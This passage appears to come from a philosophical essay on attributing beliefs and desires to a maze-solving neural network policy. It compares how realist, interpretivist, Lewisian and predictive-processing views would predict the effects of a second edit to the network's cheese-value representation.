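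People who hold these different views will agree on how the edited network moves in a given maze, since anyone can run it and see. They can disagree about what a second edit would do. Suppose an engineer finds the part of the later layers that seems to set the value of cheese, and reduces that value to zero. A realist who thinks the first edit gave the mouse a false belief about cheese predicts that it will stop walking to the empty square, while a realist who thinks the first edit made it want to be on that square predicts that it will keep going.

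An interpretivist who considers only the policy's responses to pictures has no reason to expect either result. One who follows Lewis would make the same predictions as the realist, because the physical facts about the network include what would happen after a second edit. If two readings fit all those facts equally well, the realist could still insist that one was false, but this would make no observable difference.

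Predictive processing distinctively predicts that agents will sometimes give up a reward just to gain information. An experimenter could test this by hiding cheese from an agent that has to explore. The maze network sees the whole maze at every step, so it has almost nothing to find out.
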